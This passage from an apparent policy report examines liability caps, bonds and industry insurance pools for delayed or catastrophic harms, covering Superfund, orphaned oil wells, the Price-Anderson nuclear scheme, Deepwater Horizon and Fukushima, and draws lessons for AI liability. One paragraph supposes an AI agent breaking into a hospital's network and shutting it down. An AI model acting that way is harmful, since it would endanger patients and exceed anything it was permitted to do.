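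A study of pollution, *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, partly supports the idea. It compared accidental releases across states that adopted their own versions of the Superfund law at different times. Strict liability made releases rarer and less severe, though this result appeared only when the analysis allowed for the possibility that pollution influenced which states adopted it. Small firms may have moved into riskier kinds of production, as Ringleb and Wiggins would expect, but their number did not necessarily grow. Their theory of why firms would hand off dangerous work is convincing, though the 20% figure is much less certain. The two-step cases show that large companies do separate liabilities from assets when the law lets them.

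### Toxic waste

Congress passed the Superfund law in 1980 after the discovery of old chemical dumps such as Love Canal in New York State, where a school and houses stood beside buried waste. Many of the companies responsible had closed or sold the land. Others had broken no law when they dumped the waste. The Superfund law, as the courts have read it, deals with these problems in three ways.

Liability is strict and retroactive, so a company can owe money for waste it dumped legally in 1955. It is also "joint and several", which means that any one of the responsible parties can owe the whole bill when the harm can't be divided among them. If ten companies used a landfill and eight have disappeared, the government can collect everything from the remaining two, which may then sue each other over their shares. The law applies to a site's past and present owners and operators, companies that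 sent waste there, and some of the firms that transported it.

Joint liability transfers the debts of companies that no longer exist to the survivors, as happened less formally to CertainTeed. This protects taxpayers, but it can be hard on a solvent company that contributed only a few barrels to a site. Retroactive liability is justified because it recovers money, and perhaps because it warns companies about what future legislatures might do, but it cannot have made anyone more careful in 1955.

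If no responsible party can be found or can pay, the federal government cleans up the site and the state contributes, usually a tenth of the construction cost. Taxes on oil, chemicals and corporate income originally supplied most of the federal money, so the industries that produced the waste paid to clean up after companies that had gone out of business. Congress let these taxes expire at the end of 1995, and ordinary taxpayers gradually took over the cost. The chemical tax returned in 2022 and the oil tax in 2023. The law covers cleaning land and water and restoring natural resources, but people who became ill must still sue under other laws, find a solvent defendant and prove what caused their illness.

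For a few years, private insurance seemed likely to fill part of the gap. *Environmental Risk Management through Insurance* reports that a few American insurers sold pollution cover in 1980 and at least a dozen did by 1983, with more than 40 insurers sharing the risk through a pool. By the end of 1984, the London firms that insured the insurers had withdrawn and the market had collapsed. About eight pollution insurers remained worldwide, and only two of them would cover heavy risks such as chemical plants. An insurer that covers slow-developing harm has to guess what courts and legislatures will do decades later, and it cannot raise the premium retroactively if it guesses wrong.

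### Abandoned oil and gas wells

Unlike the cost of a disease that appears decades later, the cost of sealing an oil well is foreseeable. Every well eventually has to be filled with cement and sealed, or it may leak methane into the air and brine or oil into groundwater. The owner has to pay for this after the well has stopped earning money. Large companies often sell wells as production declines, and a well may pass through several owners before the last one fails. If no solvent owner remains, the well is "orphaned" and the state has to plug it.

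The obvious solution is a bond, meaning money or a guarantee that the driller provides in advance. The United States has required bonds on federal land for decades, but it did not raise the minimums with inflation. Until 2024 a company could cover a lease with a $10,000 bond, a minimum set in 1960, or all its federal wells in a state with a $25,000 bond, a minimum set in 1951. The GAO found in 2019 that the bonds averaged about $2,100 per well, while cleaning up a well cost around $20,000 in cheap cases and $145,000 in expensive ones. More than four-fifths of the bonds it examined would not have covered even the cheap cases.

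In 2021, Daniel Raimi and colleagues studied the records of thousands of plugged wells and found that plugging a well and restoring the surface cost a median of about $76,000. At that cost, a company that abandoned 100 wells in one state would leave a bill of $7.6 million, and a $25,000 bond would cover 0.3% of it. Abandoning the wells would cost the company almost nothing beyond what it was already about to lose.

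In early 2022 the Interior Department said that states had documented more than 130,000 orphaned wells. Most are on state or private land, where state bond rules apply. Many more orphaned wells have never been recorded. Congress had committed $4.7 billion to the problem in the 2021 infrastructure law. Plugging and restoring 130,000 wells at the median cost would take about $9.9 billion, so this public money might cover about half of the documented wells.

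The Bureau of Land Management, which oversees drilling on federal land, raised its minimum bonds in 2024 to $150,000 for a lease and $500,000 for all of a company's wells in a state, with compliance deadlines extending into 2027. The company with 100 wells would then have a bond covering 6.6% of its cleanup bill, which is twenty times the previous share but still small. In February 2025, after the change of administration, the Interior Department listed the rule for review and possible repeal.

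Federal rules also make former owners of an offshore lease liable for removing the wells and platforms that were there when they owned it. A company that sells an old platform to a financially weak buyer may have to pay for its removal if the buyer fails, so it has a reason to check whether the buyer can pay. This costs the government less than paying for the removal itself, and it doesn't depend on anyone setting the right bond amount decades in advance.

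### Which AI harms would follow this pattern

The public paid in these cases largely because companies could take their profits before the costs came due, and nobody made them set aside enough money. With asbestos and toxic waste, it was also hard to prove who had caused the harm. The public paid for abandoned wells too, even though wells are usually easier to trace to the companies responsible.

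Some harms from AI could develop in a similar way. Years of using AI companions could damage the mental health of a fraction of users, and each case would have other possible causes. AI-written software could contain a flaw that attackers discover ten years later, after several other programs and programmers have altered the code. A biased model might slightly reduce many people's chances of getting a job or a loan without any of them learning why. In each case the developer might have closed or sold the product by the time researchers established the link.

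A sudden accident is different. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's network and shut it down, the victims would know when it happened and what damage it did, and the developer's logs might identify the model within days. The developer would probably still exist and would not have had decades to distribute its profits. It might still be unable to pay, but mainly because of the size of the loss rather than its timing, which is the ordinary judgment-proof problem.

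Trout favours requiring AI insurance only for catastrophic risks, not routine ones, because insurers can do the most good where markets and ordinary liability do the least to discipline firms. This approach suits the hospital example, or something much worse. It fits slow harms less easily, because each claim may look routine while the total is catastrophic. Uniroyal, for example, went bankrupt even though its average settlement was only about $2,300.

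Better records could also move a harm from one group to the other. Weil and Arnold expect that investigators can usually trace harm to a particular AI system, but this is most plausible soon after the event. If a developer deletes its logs after a few months, someone who discovers the damage ten years later may have no more evidence than an asbestos worker whose employer threw away the purchase orders.

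## Nuclear power in the United States: a liability cap backed by an industry pool

The plant responsible for a reactor accident would be easy to identify, but the damage could be many times what the plant's owner could pay. The United States has addressed this problem since 1957 through the Price-Anderson Act, which caps what the nuclear industry owes for one accident and requires plant owners to arrange in advance to pay everything up to the cap.

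### The 1957 bargain

A 1954 law allowed private companies to possess and use nuclear fuel in their own reactors, but the lack of insurance was a significant obstacle to their doing so, according to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report to Congress that consultants drafted for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Insurers had only a few reactors to spread the risk over and no record of losses to price it from, and they could face a single claim far larger than their premiums. They could offer $60 million of cover by pooling their capacity. Power companies and equipment suppliers, including General Electric, told Congress that they would probably stay out of the business unless the law limited their liability.

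These were not judgment-proof firms. General Electric would have been staking its whole business on one new line of work.

The Act capped liability for one accident at $560 million, or about $5 billion in 2019 prices. Private insurers would pay the first $60 million and the federal government up to $500 million more, so taxpayers could have to pay almost nine-tenths of the total. Congress expected to need the law for ten years to protect an infant industry, according to the economist Anthony Heyes in the magazine *Regulation* (2002).

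Congress then moved the cost to the industry in stages. Under amendments passed in 1965, each additional dollar of private insurance reduced the government's share by a dollar. In 1975 Congress added retrospective premiums, which all reactor owners would owe after a large accident at any one of their plants. The regulator licensed the 80th large reactor in November 1982. By then private insurance of $160 million, plus premiums of about $5 million per reactor, covered the full $560 million liability cap, so the government's guarantee for large reactors lapsed. Amendments in 1988 raised the cap to about $7 billion.

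The government guarantee still applies to reactors under 100 megawatts. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the example of a plant with six 77-megawatt NuScale reactors. Under the rules in force in early 2025, its owner would need at most $74 million of insurance for all six, and the government would pay the next $486 million of damage.

Congress last extended the law in 2024, by 40 years. The 2021 draft had recommended a ten-year extension so that Congress could reconsider the law as reactor technology changed. The regulator can bring new reactors into the scheme until the end of 2065, and those already in it stay covered for as long as they operate.

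### A pool of $16 billion

Each site must carry $500 million of private liability insurance, the most that insurers offer. If damage exceeds that, the owner of each of the 95 reactors in the scheme owes up to $158 million per reactor, and a court can add a surcharge of 5% if the money looks likely to run out. The figures in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* give this total:

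| Source of money | Calculation | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private insurance for the site | | $0.50 billion |
| Retrospective premiums | 95 × $158 million | $15.01 billion |
| Surcharge | 95 × $7.9 million | $0.75 billion |
| Total for one accident | | $16.26 billion |

The private insurance costs an average of about $1.5 million a year per site. Owners pay the retrospective premiums only after an accident.

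If an accident did $10 billion of harm, insurers would pay $500 million and reactor owners would split the other $9.5 billion at $100 million per reactor. The owner of the damaged reactor would pay the same $100 million for it as other owners paid for each of theirs, or 1% of the harm. The pool therefore secures money for victims but adds little to what the owner at fault could lose, so that owner's main reason to be careful is the value of its own plant.

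The money would also arrive slowly. An owner would pay at most $24.7 million per reactor a year, so collecting the full $158 million would take more than six years. The whole industry would pay about $2.3 billion a year. Earth Track's *Price-Anderson*, a critical account of the scheme, points out that delayed payments are worth less. With interest at 5% and the first payment a year after the accident, the $15 billion of retrospective premiums would be worth about $12.6 billion on the day of the accident. The pool also shrinks by $158 million whenever a reactor leaves it, and the number of operating reactors fell from 110 in 1996 to 94 in 2020.

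Congress set the yearly limit to protect owners' finances. Arceneaux and colleagues estimated that the companies they examined could afford an annual charge of between $20 million and $50 million. Smaller companies and those with several reactors might be unable to pay a higher charge. Under the current limit, a company with ten reactors would owe $247 million a year for another company's accident.

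### What victims have to prove

Price-Anderson makes the reactor's owner responsible for all the public's claims, a rule known as channelling. If a faulty valve causes a release of radiation, the plant's insurance and the pool, rather than the valve's manufacturer, pay the victims. Victims do not have to find out which contractor was to blame. Trout (2024), who proposes a similar scheme for AI in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, adds that channelling lets insurers commit more money to the industry because they face less litigation and a smaller total risk. The drawback is that the manufacturer has less reason to make good valves, unless the plant's owner checks them.

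Victims have no other source of insurance money, because all American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents. A family whose house becomes uninhabitable after such an accident cannot claim on its home insurance.

Since 1966, owners have also had to give up most of their legal defences if the regulator declares a severe release an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". Claimants then have to prove only that the released material harmed them and how much the harm cost them. This is a form of strict liability. Proving the cause would still be hard for someone who developed cancer 20 years later, just as it is for many victims of toxic waste.

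Once payments pass 15% of the available funds, a federal court must approve a plan for who gets paid first. If the money runs out, the law commits Congress to consider further compensation but provides no source of funds for it. In 1988 Congress described its goal as "full and prompt compensation", but it did not guarantee this, so victims would depend on what a later Congress decided.

Some foreseeable accidents would exceed the cap. Plant owners' own risk assessments put the off-site costs of their most extreme accidents at between $6 billion and $57 billion. The pool could cover a $6 billion accident in full, but a $57 billion accident would leave victims and taxpayers to bear about $40 billion. The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan cost more than the highest of these estimates.

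### Three Mile Island

The largest claims so far followed the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Insurers had money available by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave the area. The insurers advanced living expenses to evacuated families, some of whom later returned the unspent money, and paid lost wages to more than 600 people and families. They also settled a class action over local economic losses. The last lawsuits ended in 2003.

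The insurers paid about $71 million, of which $42 million went to claims and $29 million to expenses such as legal costs. The accident used about half of the $140 million in coverage that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission says was available at the time.

Three Mile Island is good evidence that the scheme can pay modest claims quickly, but weak evidence of how it would handle a disaster, because the accident had no detectable effect on anyone's health. No American accident has yet done enough harm to the public to exhaust the private insurance, so the retrospective premiums, which make up most of the pool, remain untested.

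Cleaning up the plant took about 12 years and cost $973 million, almost 14 times what the insurers paid for harm to the public. The regulator later required owners to insure their own sites as well, and the minimum coverage is now $1.06 billion.

### Estimating the implicit subsidy

Economists call the cap an implicit subsidy, because it spares plant owners the cost of insuring against losses above it. They usually measure this as the expected loss above the cap:

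S = ∫ (L − C) f(L) dL, for all L above C

Here S is the subsidy for one reactor in one year, L is the damage to the public, C is the cap and f(L) is the probability density of L. If only one accident is possible, with harm H and yearly probability p, the formula becomes S = p × (H − C). For example, a one-in-a-million yearly chance of $100 billion of harm, with a cap of $16 billion, gives a subsidy of $84,000 a year. If the chance is one in 10,000, the subsidy is $8.4 million a year.

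Nobody knows the true probability of a severe nuclear accident, so Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, tried to infer it from what insurers charged. In the mid-1980s, a reactor owner paid about $400,000 a year for $160 million of cover, and Dubin and Rothwell took $280,000 of that to be expected claims. The regulator had estimated that a worst-case accident, with $10 billion of property damage, had a chance of 8 in 10 million per reactor per year. Dubin and Rothwell fitted a curve to these two estimates and used it to calculate the expected loss above the liability cap.

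Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) argued that an earlier paper was based on a misreading of the insurance contracts and overstated the subsidy by a factor of four to ten. Horst (2006), in *The Economics of Nuclear Power*, found that both papers had left a term out of the equation for the curve. Restoring it cut the estimated subsidy under the 1988 cap from $2.3 million to $3,000.

| Estimate, per reactor per year | Worst accident considered | Under the $560 million cap | Under the higher caps since 1988 |
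| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dubin and Rothwell | $10 billion | $60 million | $22 million |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes | $10 billion | $13.3 million | $2.3 million |
| Horst, same method with the term restored | $10 billion | $33,000 | $3,000 |
| Horst, revised model | $500 billion | $5.1 million | $3.2 million |
| Congressional Budget Office | $500 billion | | $600,000 |

A rough check supports Horst's correction. With a cap of about $7.2 billion and a worst case of $10 billion, no accident could leave more than $2.8 billion unpaid. For the subsidy to average $2.3 million per reactor per year, each reactor would need to have a worst-case accident about once in 1,200 years. A fleet of 100 reactors would then have one about every 12 years.

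The corrected curve is not believable either. It implies that each reactor has an almost 7% chance every year of causing more than $1 million of off-site damage, which would mean about seven such accidents a year across the country. Horst therefore built a revised model with a much lower accident rate. With a worst case of $10 billion, its estimate under the 1988 cap was also about $3,000. Raising that one assumption to $500 billion, a figure he admits is arbitrary, increased the estimate about a thousandfold, to $3.2 million.

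*Results and Implications of the Analysis*, a chapter of a 2008 Congressional Budget Office study of nuclear power's costs, estimated the subsidy at about $600,000 a year. It based the estimate on engineering studies of accidents instead of insurance premiums, and counted deaths and injuries as well as property damage. But the inputs it gives, a $500 billion accident that happens 3 times in 100 million years, imply an expected cost of $15,000 a year. The chapter does not explain the fortyfold difference.

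Heyes came to distrust inferring the risk from premiums, as his own paper had done, because the method assumes that somebody at the insurance company knows the true odds, and he was sure that nobody there did. "I know squat about nuclear power," he wrote. He guessed that the subsidy was between 0.5 and 30 cents per kilowatt-hour, but those figures are doubtful too. He equated his 1998 estimate of $2.3 million per reactor per year with 2 or 3 cents per kilowatt-hour, but a large reactor produces roughly 8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so the estimate works out to about 0.03 cents.

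The subsidy is probably a small part of the cost of nuclear power, unless severe accidents are far more likely than engineers believe. The Congressional Budget Office calculated that even $6 million a year would add 1% to the cost of electricity from a new plant. The figure would reach 8% if each reactor had about a one-in-10,000 chance each year of causing $500 billion of damage, or roughly one such accident per century in a fleet of 95. That is thousands of times the rate estimated in engineering studies, but nobody has enough experience of severe accidents to rule it out.

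### The argument over the word "subsidy"

The industry has long rejected the term "subsidy". Marvin Fertel of the Nuclear Energy Institute, its trade association, told the Senate in 2002 that the price of electricity already includes the cost of Price-Anderson cover. Others have argued that there is no subsidy until damages from an accident exceed the cap. Heyes answered that if the government paid for his car insurance, he would be better off whether or not he crashed. He also pointed out that the cover Fertel described stops at the cap, while the subsidy applies above it. Heyes's argument is stronger, and the Department of Energy and the nuclear regulator had both described the liability limits as a subsidy before he did.

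A better reply compares the Act with what would happen without it. *Does the US Subsidize Nuclear Power Insurance?* (Rothwell, 2002) makes this comparison, using ordinary bankruptcy as the alternative. It concludes that the public is better protected with the Act, according to a passage reproduced in *Quantifying the Price-Anderson "subsidy"* on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights. Without such a scheme, a hazardous business normally buys what insurance it can and goes bankrupt if the damage exceeds what it can pay. Suppose a subsidiary with $2 billion in assets and insurance causes $100 billion of harm. Victims would get $2 billion under ordinary law, compared with about $16 billion from the pool.

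In a related criticism, Horst argues that estimates based on the expected loss above the cap can exaggerate what plant owners gain. A company that would go bankrupt after losing $5 billion gains nothing from being excused from paying for losses far above that amount. If it would close the plant rather than insure in full, the cap is worth at most the profit it makes by staying open. The expected loss above the cap is still a fair measure of the risk that victims and taxpayers carry.

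This reply works only if bankruptcy is the alternative. Congress could instead have required owners to insure for much more, or to leave the business if they couldn't. Legal Planet's *Risk Subsidies and the Future of Nuclear Power in the U.S* (2016) objects that the Act removes plant owners' need to buy adequate insurance. The article is open to nuclear power as a response to climate change, but argues that any comparison with other energy sources should include the risks that the law lets the industry pass on. Heyes adds that the infant-industry argument no longer applied by 2002. If the government wanted to support nuclear power, he would have preferred a cash grant, which would not weaken owners' incentive to be careful.

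The liability cap may be worth far more to a plant owner than the formula's figure of less than 1% of costs, because without the cap the owner could not buy full protection at all. That could explain why the industry fought so hard for it. The figure is an average, so it doesn't reflect the value of protection against a loss that could destroy a company, and no insurer sells unlimited cover at the expected cost of claims. The anti-nuclear group NIRS quotes the insurers' own testimony that nuclear risks present "normally overwhelming obstacles".

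### Did the scheme make reactors safer?

Supporters argue that the insurance arrangements both paid claims and improved safety. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that sells all the private liability cover, sends its own engineers into plants. According to its *Engineering for Safety*, the engineers gather information for setting premiums and recommend ways to make losses less likely or smaller.

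The industry also inspects itself through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the utilities founded after Three Mile Island. They have reason to watch each other, since an accident at the worst-run plant would cost every owner up to $158 million per reactor and could turn the public against all of them. Trout cites an example from J. V. Rees's 1996 book *Hostages of Each Other*, in which one utility ignored INPO's warnings. INPO passed the warnings to the company's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

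Peer pressure of this kind is plausible, but Price-Anderson is only partly responsible for it. INPO's hold over the utilities comes partly from property insurance, which Price-Anderson does not require. The regulator requires owners to insure their own sites, and only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by the utilities, sells that insurance. NEIL requires its members to join INPO. It can also charge members up to ten times their annual premium after heavy losses, and members without a good credit rating must provide collateral, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *AM Best Affirms Credit Ratings of Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited and Subsidiary*. The utilities would therefore have reason to watch each other even without the liability pool.

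Liability premiums are also small compared with the costs of running a plant badly. The average site pays about $1.5 million a year in premiums, so even a large discount for safety would save little. After a near-accident at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, the regulator fined the owner about $6 million, but the owner reportedly spent hundreds of millions on repairs and replacement power.

Horst describes a test of whether liability affects safety. An accident near a city would do more harm, so if owners expected to pay for that harm, they should have improved plants in crowded areas faster. In a separate study, Dubin and Rothwell did not find this pattern. They found that owners of unreliable plants made improvements faster, which suggests that lost production mattered more to owners than potential claims from neighbours. The result is consistent with a scheme in which what the owner pays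 hardly depends on how many people live nearby, though regulators may have pushed all plants to improve at a similar pace.

The rival explanation is that licensing and federal inspection were mostly responsible for plant safety. The regulator can close a plant, which no liability insurer can do. In Horst's model, strict safety rules can more than make up for a low cap by forcing owners to spend on safety what they save on insurance. Heyes was less confident in regulation, because owners keep some discretion that inspectors cannot remove. When the Three Mile Island accident happened in 1979, federal regulators had licensed the plant and Price-Anderson had been law for 22 years, so neither was enough to prevent it.

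After the accident, the regulator tightened its rules at about the same time as the utilities set up INPO. Every plant was subject to both, so comparing plants can't separate their effects. The dismissals that Rees describes don't show which mattered more either, because INPO had taken its warnings to the regulator as well as to the board.

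## Damage beyond the limit: Deepwater Horizon and Fukushima

The Price-Anderson cap remains untested, but two disasters less than a year apart, at an American oil well and a Japanese nuclear plant, caused damage far beyond the sums set in each country's law. American law capped an offshore oil company's damages at $75 million. Japanese law set no limit on what a nuclear operator owed, but required it to arrange only ¥120 billion of cover in advance.

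### What the American cap covered

In April 2010 a well that BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico blew out. The explosion killed 11 workers on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig that BP had hired from Transocean, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. A federal judge later put the spill at 3.19 million barrels.

Congress had passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990, the year after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska. The Act makes the holder of an offshore lease strictly liable for a spill. The holder owes the full cost of removing the oil, plus damages for lost earnings, spoiled property and injured wildlife. The $75 million cap applied only to the damages.

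Other claims fell outside the Act. The families of the dead workers could sue under other laws, the federal government could fine BP for each barrel spilled, and the Gulf states could impose liability of their own. A company also loses the cap if the spill was caused by gross negligence (carelessness far worse than ordinary carelessness), wilful misconduct, or a breach of a federal safety rule by the company or its contractor. The last condition makes the cap easy to lose, because offshore drilling is heavily regulated and investigators of a blowout will often find that a broken rule contributed to it.

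BP gave up the cap before any court had ruled on it. In June 2010, under pressure from President Obama, it promised $20 billion for claims. In October its lawyers told the court that BP would not rely on the cap, though they denied gross negligence. BP would probably have lost if it had argued that the cap applied, and it wanted to keep drilling in the Gulf, where the federal government awards the leases. It could also afford to pay, since its market value was roughly $180 billion before the accident.

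In 2014 Judge Carl Barbier found that BP had been grossly negligent. He gave it 67% of the blame, Transocean 30% and Halliburton, which had cemented the well, 3%. The finding raised the maximum fine from $1,100 to $4,300 a barrel, or from $3.5 billion to $13.7 billion for the whole spill. BP agreed the next year to settle the federal and state claims, as Smith (2015) reported in *BP to pay $18 billion to settle all federal, state claims*. The final settlement came to $20.8 billion, including a $5.5 billion fine and up to $8.8 billion for damage to nature.

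By early 2018 BP put its total cost at about $65 billion, more than 800 times the cap, although the cap never applied to much of it. BP is still paying, and its finance chief told investors that it had paid $1.2 billion towards the settlement in 2025, according to MarketBeat's *BP Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*. Restoration is also slow. The Deepwater Horizon Trustees' *2025 Annual Reports* (2026) put the total invested at $3.34 billion, less than two-fifths of the money for restoring nature.

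BP's shareholders and the public shared the cost of the Deepwater Horizon spill, although BP could have paid for all of it. In July 2016 the company put the cost at $61.6 billion before tax and $44 billion after tax. A business can usually deduct clean-up costs and compensation from its taxable profits, so governments lost tax revenue equal to more than a quarter of the bill.

### Transocean and the law of 1851

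Transocean tried to use a much older limit. The Limitation of Liability Act of 1851 lets a shipowner limit its liability to the value of the ship after the accident, plus any freight due for the voyage. A floating drilling rig counts as a ship, and this one had sunk. Three weeks after the explosion, Transocean asked a court in Houston to cap its liability at about $27 million. Its insurers paid it about $560 million for the lost rig.

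The 1851 law does not limit claims under the Oil Pollution Act, but it could have limited other claims, such as those of the injured workers. It protects an owner only if the owner neither contributed to nor knew of the faults that caused the accident. Barbier refused to apply the limit because he traced some of the faults to Transocean itself as well as to its crew.

Transocean still avoided most of the cost. It paid the federal government $1.4 billion in civil and criminal penalties, but BP had promised in the drilling contract to cover claims for pollution from the well. Barbier enforced that promise for compensation, though not for fines. The contract between the two companies had in effect channelled liability to BP, which was harmless to the victims only because BP had enough money to pay them.

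### If a small company had drilled the well

BOEM, the federal bureau that manages offshore leases, requires operators to show they can pay for a spill. In federal waters the amount ranges from $35 million to $150 million, depending on how much oil the worst spill could release. Companies with strong finances can rely on their own balance sheets instead of buying cover.

BP spent more than $14 billion on the response and clean-up. If a company with $1 billion in assets and $150 million of insurance had drilled the well alone, it could have paid about 8% of that, with nothing left for people who had lost their livelihoods. A federal fund financed by a tax on oil could have added at most $1 billion, its limit per spill at the time. The clean-up alone would have bankrupted the company, so it would have made almost no difference whether the law capped damages at $75 million or left them unlimited.

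A rich partner could have changed that. Anadarko owned a quarter of the lease and took no part in running the rig, but the court held it liable for the spill as well. Anadarko paid BP $4 billion to settle their dispute over the costs. Such a partner has a reason to check who is drilling, as does the former owner of an offshore lease.

The case of Taylor Energy, a small Louisiana company, shows how the money can run out. A hurricane toppled one of its platforms in 2004, and oil leaked from the site for years. Taylor sold its oil and gas business in 2008. In a 2021 settlement, it agreed to turn over everything it had left, including about $43 million for fines, clean-up and damage to nature. The government also received $432 million, about ten times as much, from a trust fund it had earlier made Taylor set up to pay for sealing the wells.

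After the BP spill, some senators proposed raising the cap to $10 billion, and the House of Representatives passed a bill to abolish it. Opponents objected that smaller companies would not be able to buy insurance and would have to leave the Gulf to the largest ones. The Senate passed neither measure.

This objection applies more to compulsory insurance than to the cap. A higher cap would have let victims claim more from a small company, but the company would have had no more money to pay them. To make more money available, Congress would have had to require more insurance, and some small companies might then have closed. By Shavell's reasoning, that would be the right outcome for any company whose profits could not pay for the premium.

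The cap has since risen only with inflation, so it is worth about the same as when Congress set it in 1990, although prices have more than doubled. BOEM (2014) made the first adjustment, to about $134 million, and BOEM (2023) raised the cap from $137.7 million to $167.8 million.

### Unlimited liability in Japan

In March 2011, a tsunami cut off power at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three of its reactors melted down. More than 150,000 people left their homes. Under a 1961 law, the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), was strictly liable for all the damage, and victims could not claim from its suppliers.

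Private insurers would not cover earthquakes or tsunamis, so TEPCO had bought that part of its required ¥120 billion of cover from the state for a small fee. The state therefore insured even the first layer of the loss.

The law also excused an operator if an exceptionally grave natural disaster had caused the accident. TEPCO could have argued that the earthquake and tsunami qualified, but the government made clear that it disagreed. TEPCO, which needed the government's help to survive, did not pursue the argument.

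TEPCO's market value before the accident was about ¥3.4 trillion. The company's latest estimate of the compensation it will owe is ¥13.8 trillion (roughly $90 billion), about four times as much. That estimate excludes the cost of dismantling the reactors.

A company in this position would normally go bankrupt. But TEPCO supplied Tokyo's electricity, and in a bankruptcy Japanese law would have put its bondholders ahead of the evacuees in claims on its assets. Parliament instead created a state body to keep the company in business. Critics of the rescue wanted shareholders and lenders to take their losses before the public paid anything. Shareholders lost most of their money when the share price collapsed, though bankruptcy could have left them with nothing. Bondholders were paid in full.

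The state gives this body, the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation, special bonds that it can exchange for cash. When TEPCO has to pay victims, the corporation cashes some of the bonds and gives TEPCO the money as a grant. TEPCO does not record the grant as a debt, so it remains solvent on paper. In 2012 the corporation also bought ¥1 trillion of new TEPCO shares and gained just over half of the voting rights, which is why The Japan News describes TEPCO as "effectively nationalized".

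By July 2026 the company had received ¥188.9 billion under its indemnity contracts with the state, according to TEPCO's *Financial Assistance from the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation* (2026). This was more than ¥120 billion because a neighbouring plant had its own contract. The grants total ¥11.56 trillion, according to a later TEPCO notice, or about 60 times the indemnity payments.

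Unlimited liability does not seem to have made TEPCO especially careful. In 2008 its own engineers calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the plant, far above its defences, but managers asked for more research instead of building a higher wall. The judgment-proof model predicts this sort of neglect, although the managers may instead not have believed the calculation. In 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four former executives to pay the company ¥13 trillion, far more than they could afford, and an appeal court overturned the order in 2025.

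### Who is repaying the Japanese state

Japan's Board of Audit, which checks the government's accounts, reported in November 2026 on how the state will recover the money it provided for TEPCO's compensation payments, according to *東電の賠償に充てた国の資金、回収は最短2050年度* from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026). TEPCO had paid ¥11.7 trillion in compensation by March 2026. Of this, ¥7.9 trillion went to evacuees, businesses and other victims, and the rest reimbursed public bodies for removing and storing contaminated soil. The state has committed ¥15.4 trillion in bonds to cover the final bill.

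Japan's nuclear companies together pay the corporation ¥195 billion a year, including ¥67.5 billion from TEPCO. TEPCO also makes a special payment that varies with its profits. This was zero in fiscal 2022, when high fuel prices caused a loss, and ¥230 billion, ¥70 billion and ¥40 billion in the following years. The corporation also expects to sell its TEPCO shares at a gain, and the state contributes some of its own money for storing the soil.

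The other nuclear companies therefore together pay about ¥127 billion a year after an accident at a plant they did not run. This resembles the retrospective premiums in the American nuclear pool, except that Japan devised the charge after the accident. Households pay much of the cost through their electricity bills.

The Board of Audit calculated when the state would recover the whole ¥15.4 trillion. In the planned case, TEPCO's special payment is ¥50 billion a year until 2032 and ¥100 billion after that.

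| TEPCO's special payment | Gain from selling TEPCO shares | Recovery complete (fiscal year) | TEPCO's total payments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As planned | ¥4.0 trillion | 2050 | ¥5.1 trillion |
| As planned | ¥1.0 trillion | 2059 | ¥6.6 trillion |
| Stays at ¥40 billion a year | ¥4.0 trillion | 2054 | ¥4.5 trillion |
| Stays at ¥40 billion a year | ¥1.0 trillion | 2065 | ¥5.6 trillion |

Even if everything goes to plan, TEPCO will pay only a third of the money. The plan depends on an average share price of ¥1,500, but the average in fiscal 2025 was ¥615. The third row shows how the cost can move to other companies. If TEPCO's special payment stays low, the recovery takes four years longer, but TEPCO pays about ¥600 billion less in total because the rest of the industry keeps contributing in the meantime.

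These dates do not account for interest, which taxpayers pay. The state finances the grants with one-year loans, which cost very little while Japanese interest rates were at zero. At the average rate in March 2026, about 1.3%, the interest would be ¥102 billion a year, twice the interest the state had paid in the previous 15 years combined.

Earlier forecasts were too optimistic. In 2013 the Board of Audit expected the state to recover ¥5 trillion within 31 years, according to The Japan Times' *Taxpayers take note state may need 31 years to recoup ¥5 trillion* (2013). The amount to be recovered has since tripled. Dismantling the plant will cost at least another ¥5.8 trillion, and The Japan News puts the total cost of the accident at about ¥23 trillion.

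TEPCO's latest business plan keeps a target of about ¥500 billion a year for compensation and decommissioning. It assumes that each reactor it restarts will add about ¥100 billion to annual earnings, according to Adnkronos' *TEPCO Submits New Biz Reconstruction Plan* (2026). The government oversees nuclear safety, but it is also the main owner of TEPCO, which can repay it faster by running reactors. TEPCO may also sell outside firms a majority stake in its nonnuclear operations, according to *TEPCO May Give Outside Firms Majority Stake in Nonnuclear Biz* (2026). A sale could raise cash for victims now, but it would leave less of TEPCO's later profit to repay the state.

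The state pays all this even though Japan's Supreme Court ruled in June 2022 that the government was not liable for the accident. Some evacuees settled their case against TEPCO only in August 2026, more than 15 years after the meltdowns, as The Japan Times' *Evacuees from Fukushima nuclear meltdown reach settlement with Tepco* (2026) reported.

### Oil tankers

In both disasters, the firm's wealth and conduct mattered more than whether the law capped its liability. The American cap did not protect BP, which was grossly negligent and rich enough to pay. Japanese law set no cap, but the plant's operator could not pay the victims' claims. The international rules for oil tankers avoid relying on the firm's wealth or conduct by combining a cap with compulsory insurance up to the cap and a second source of money above it.

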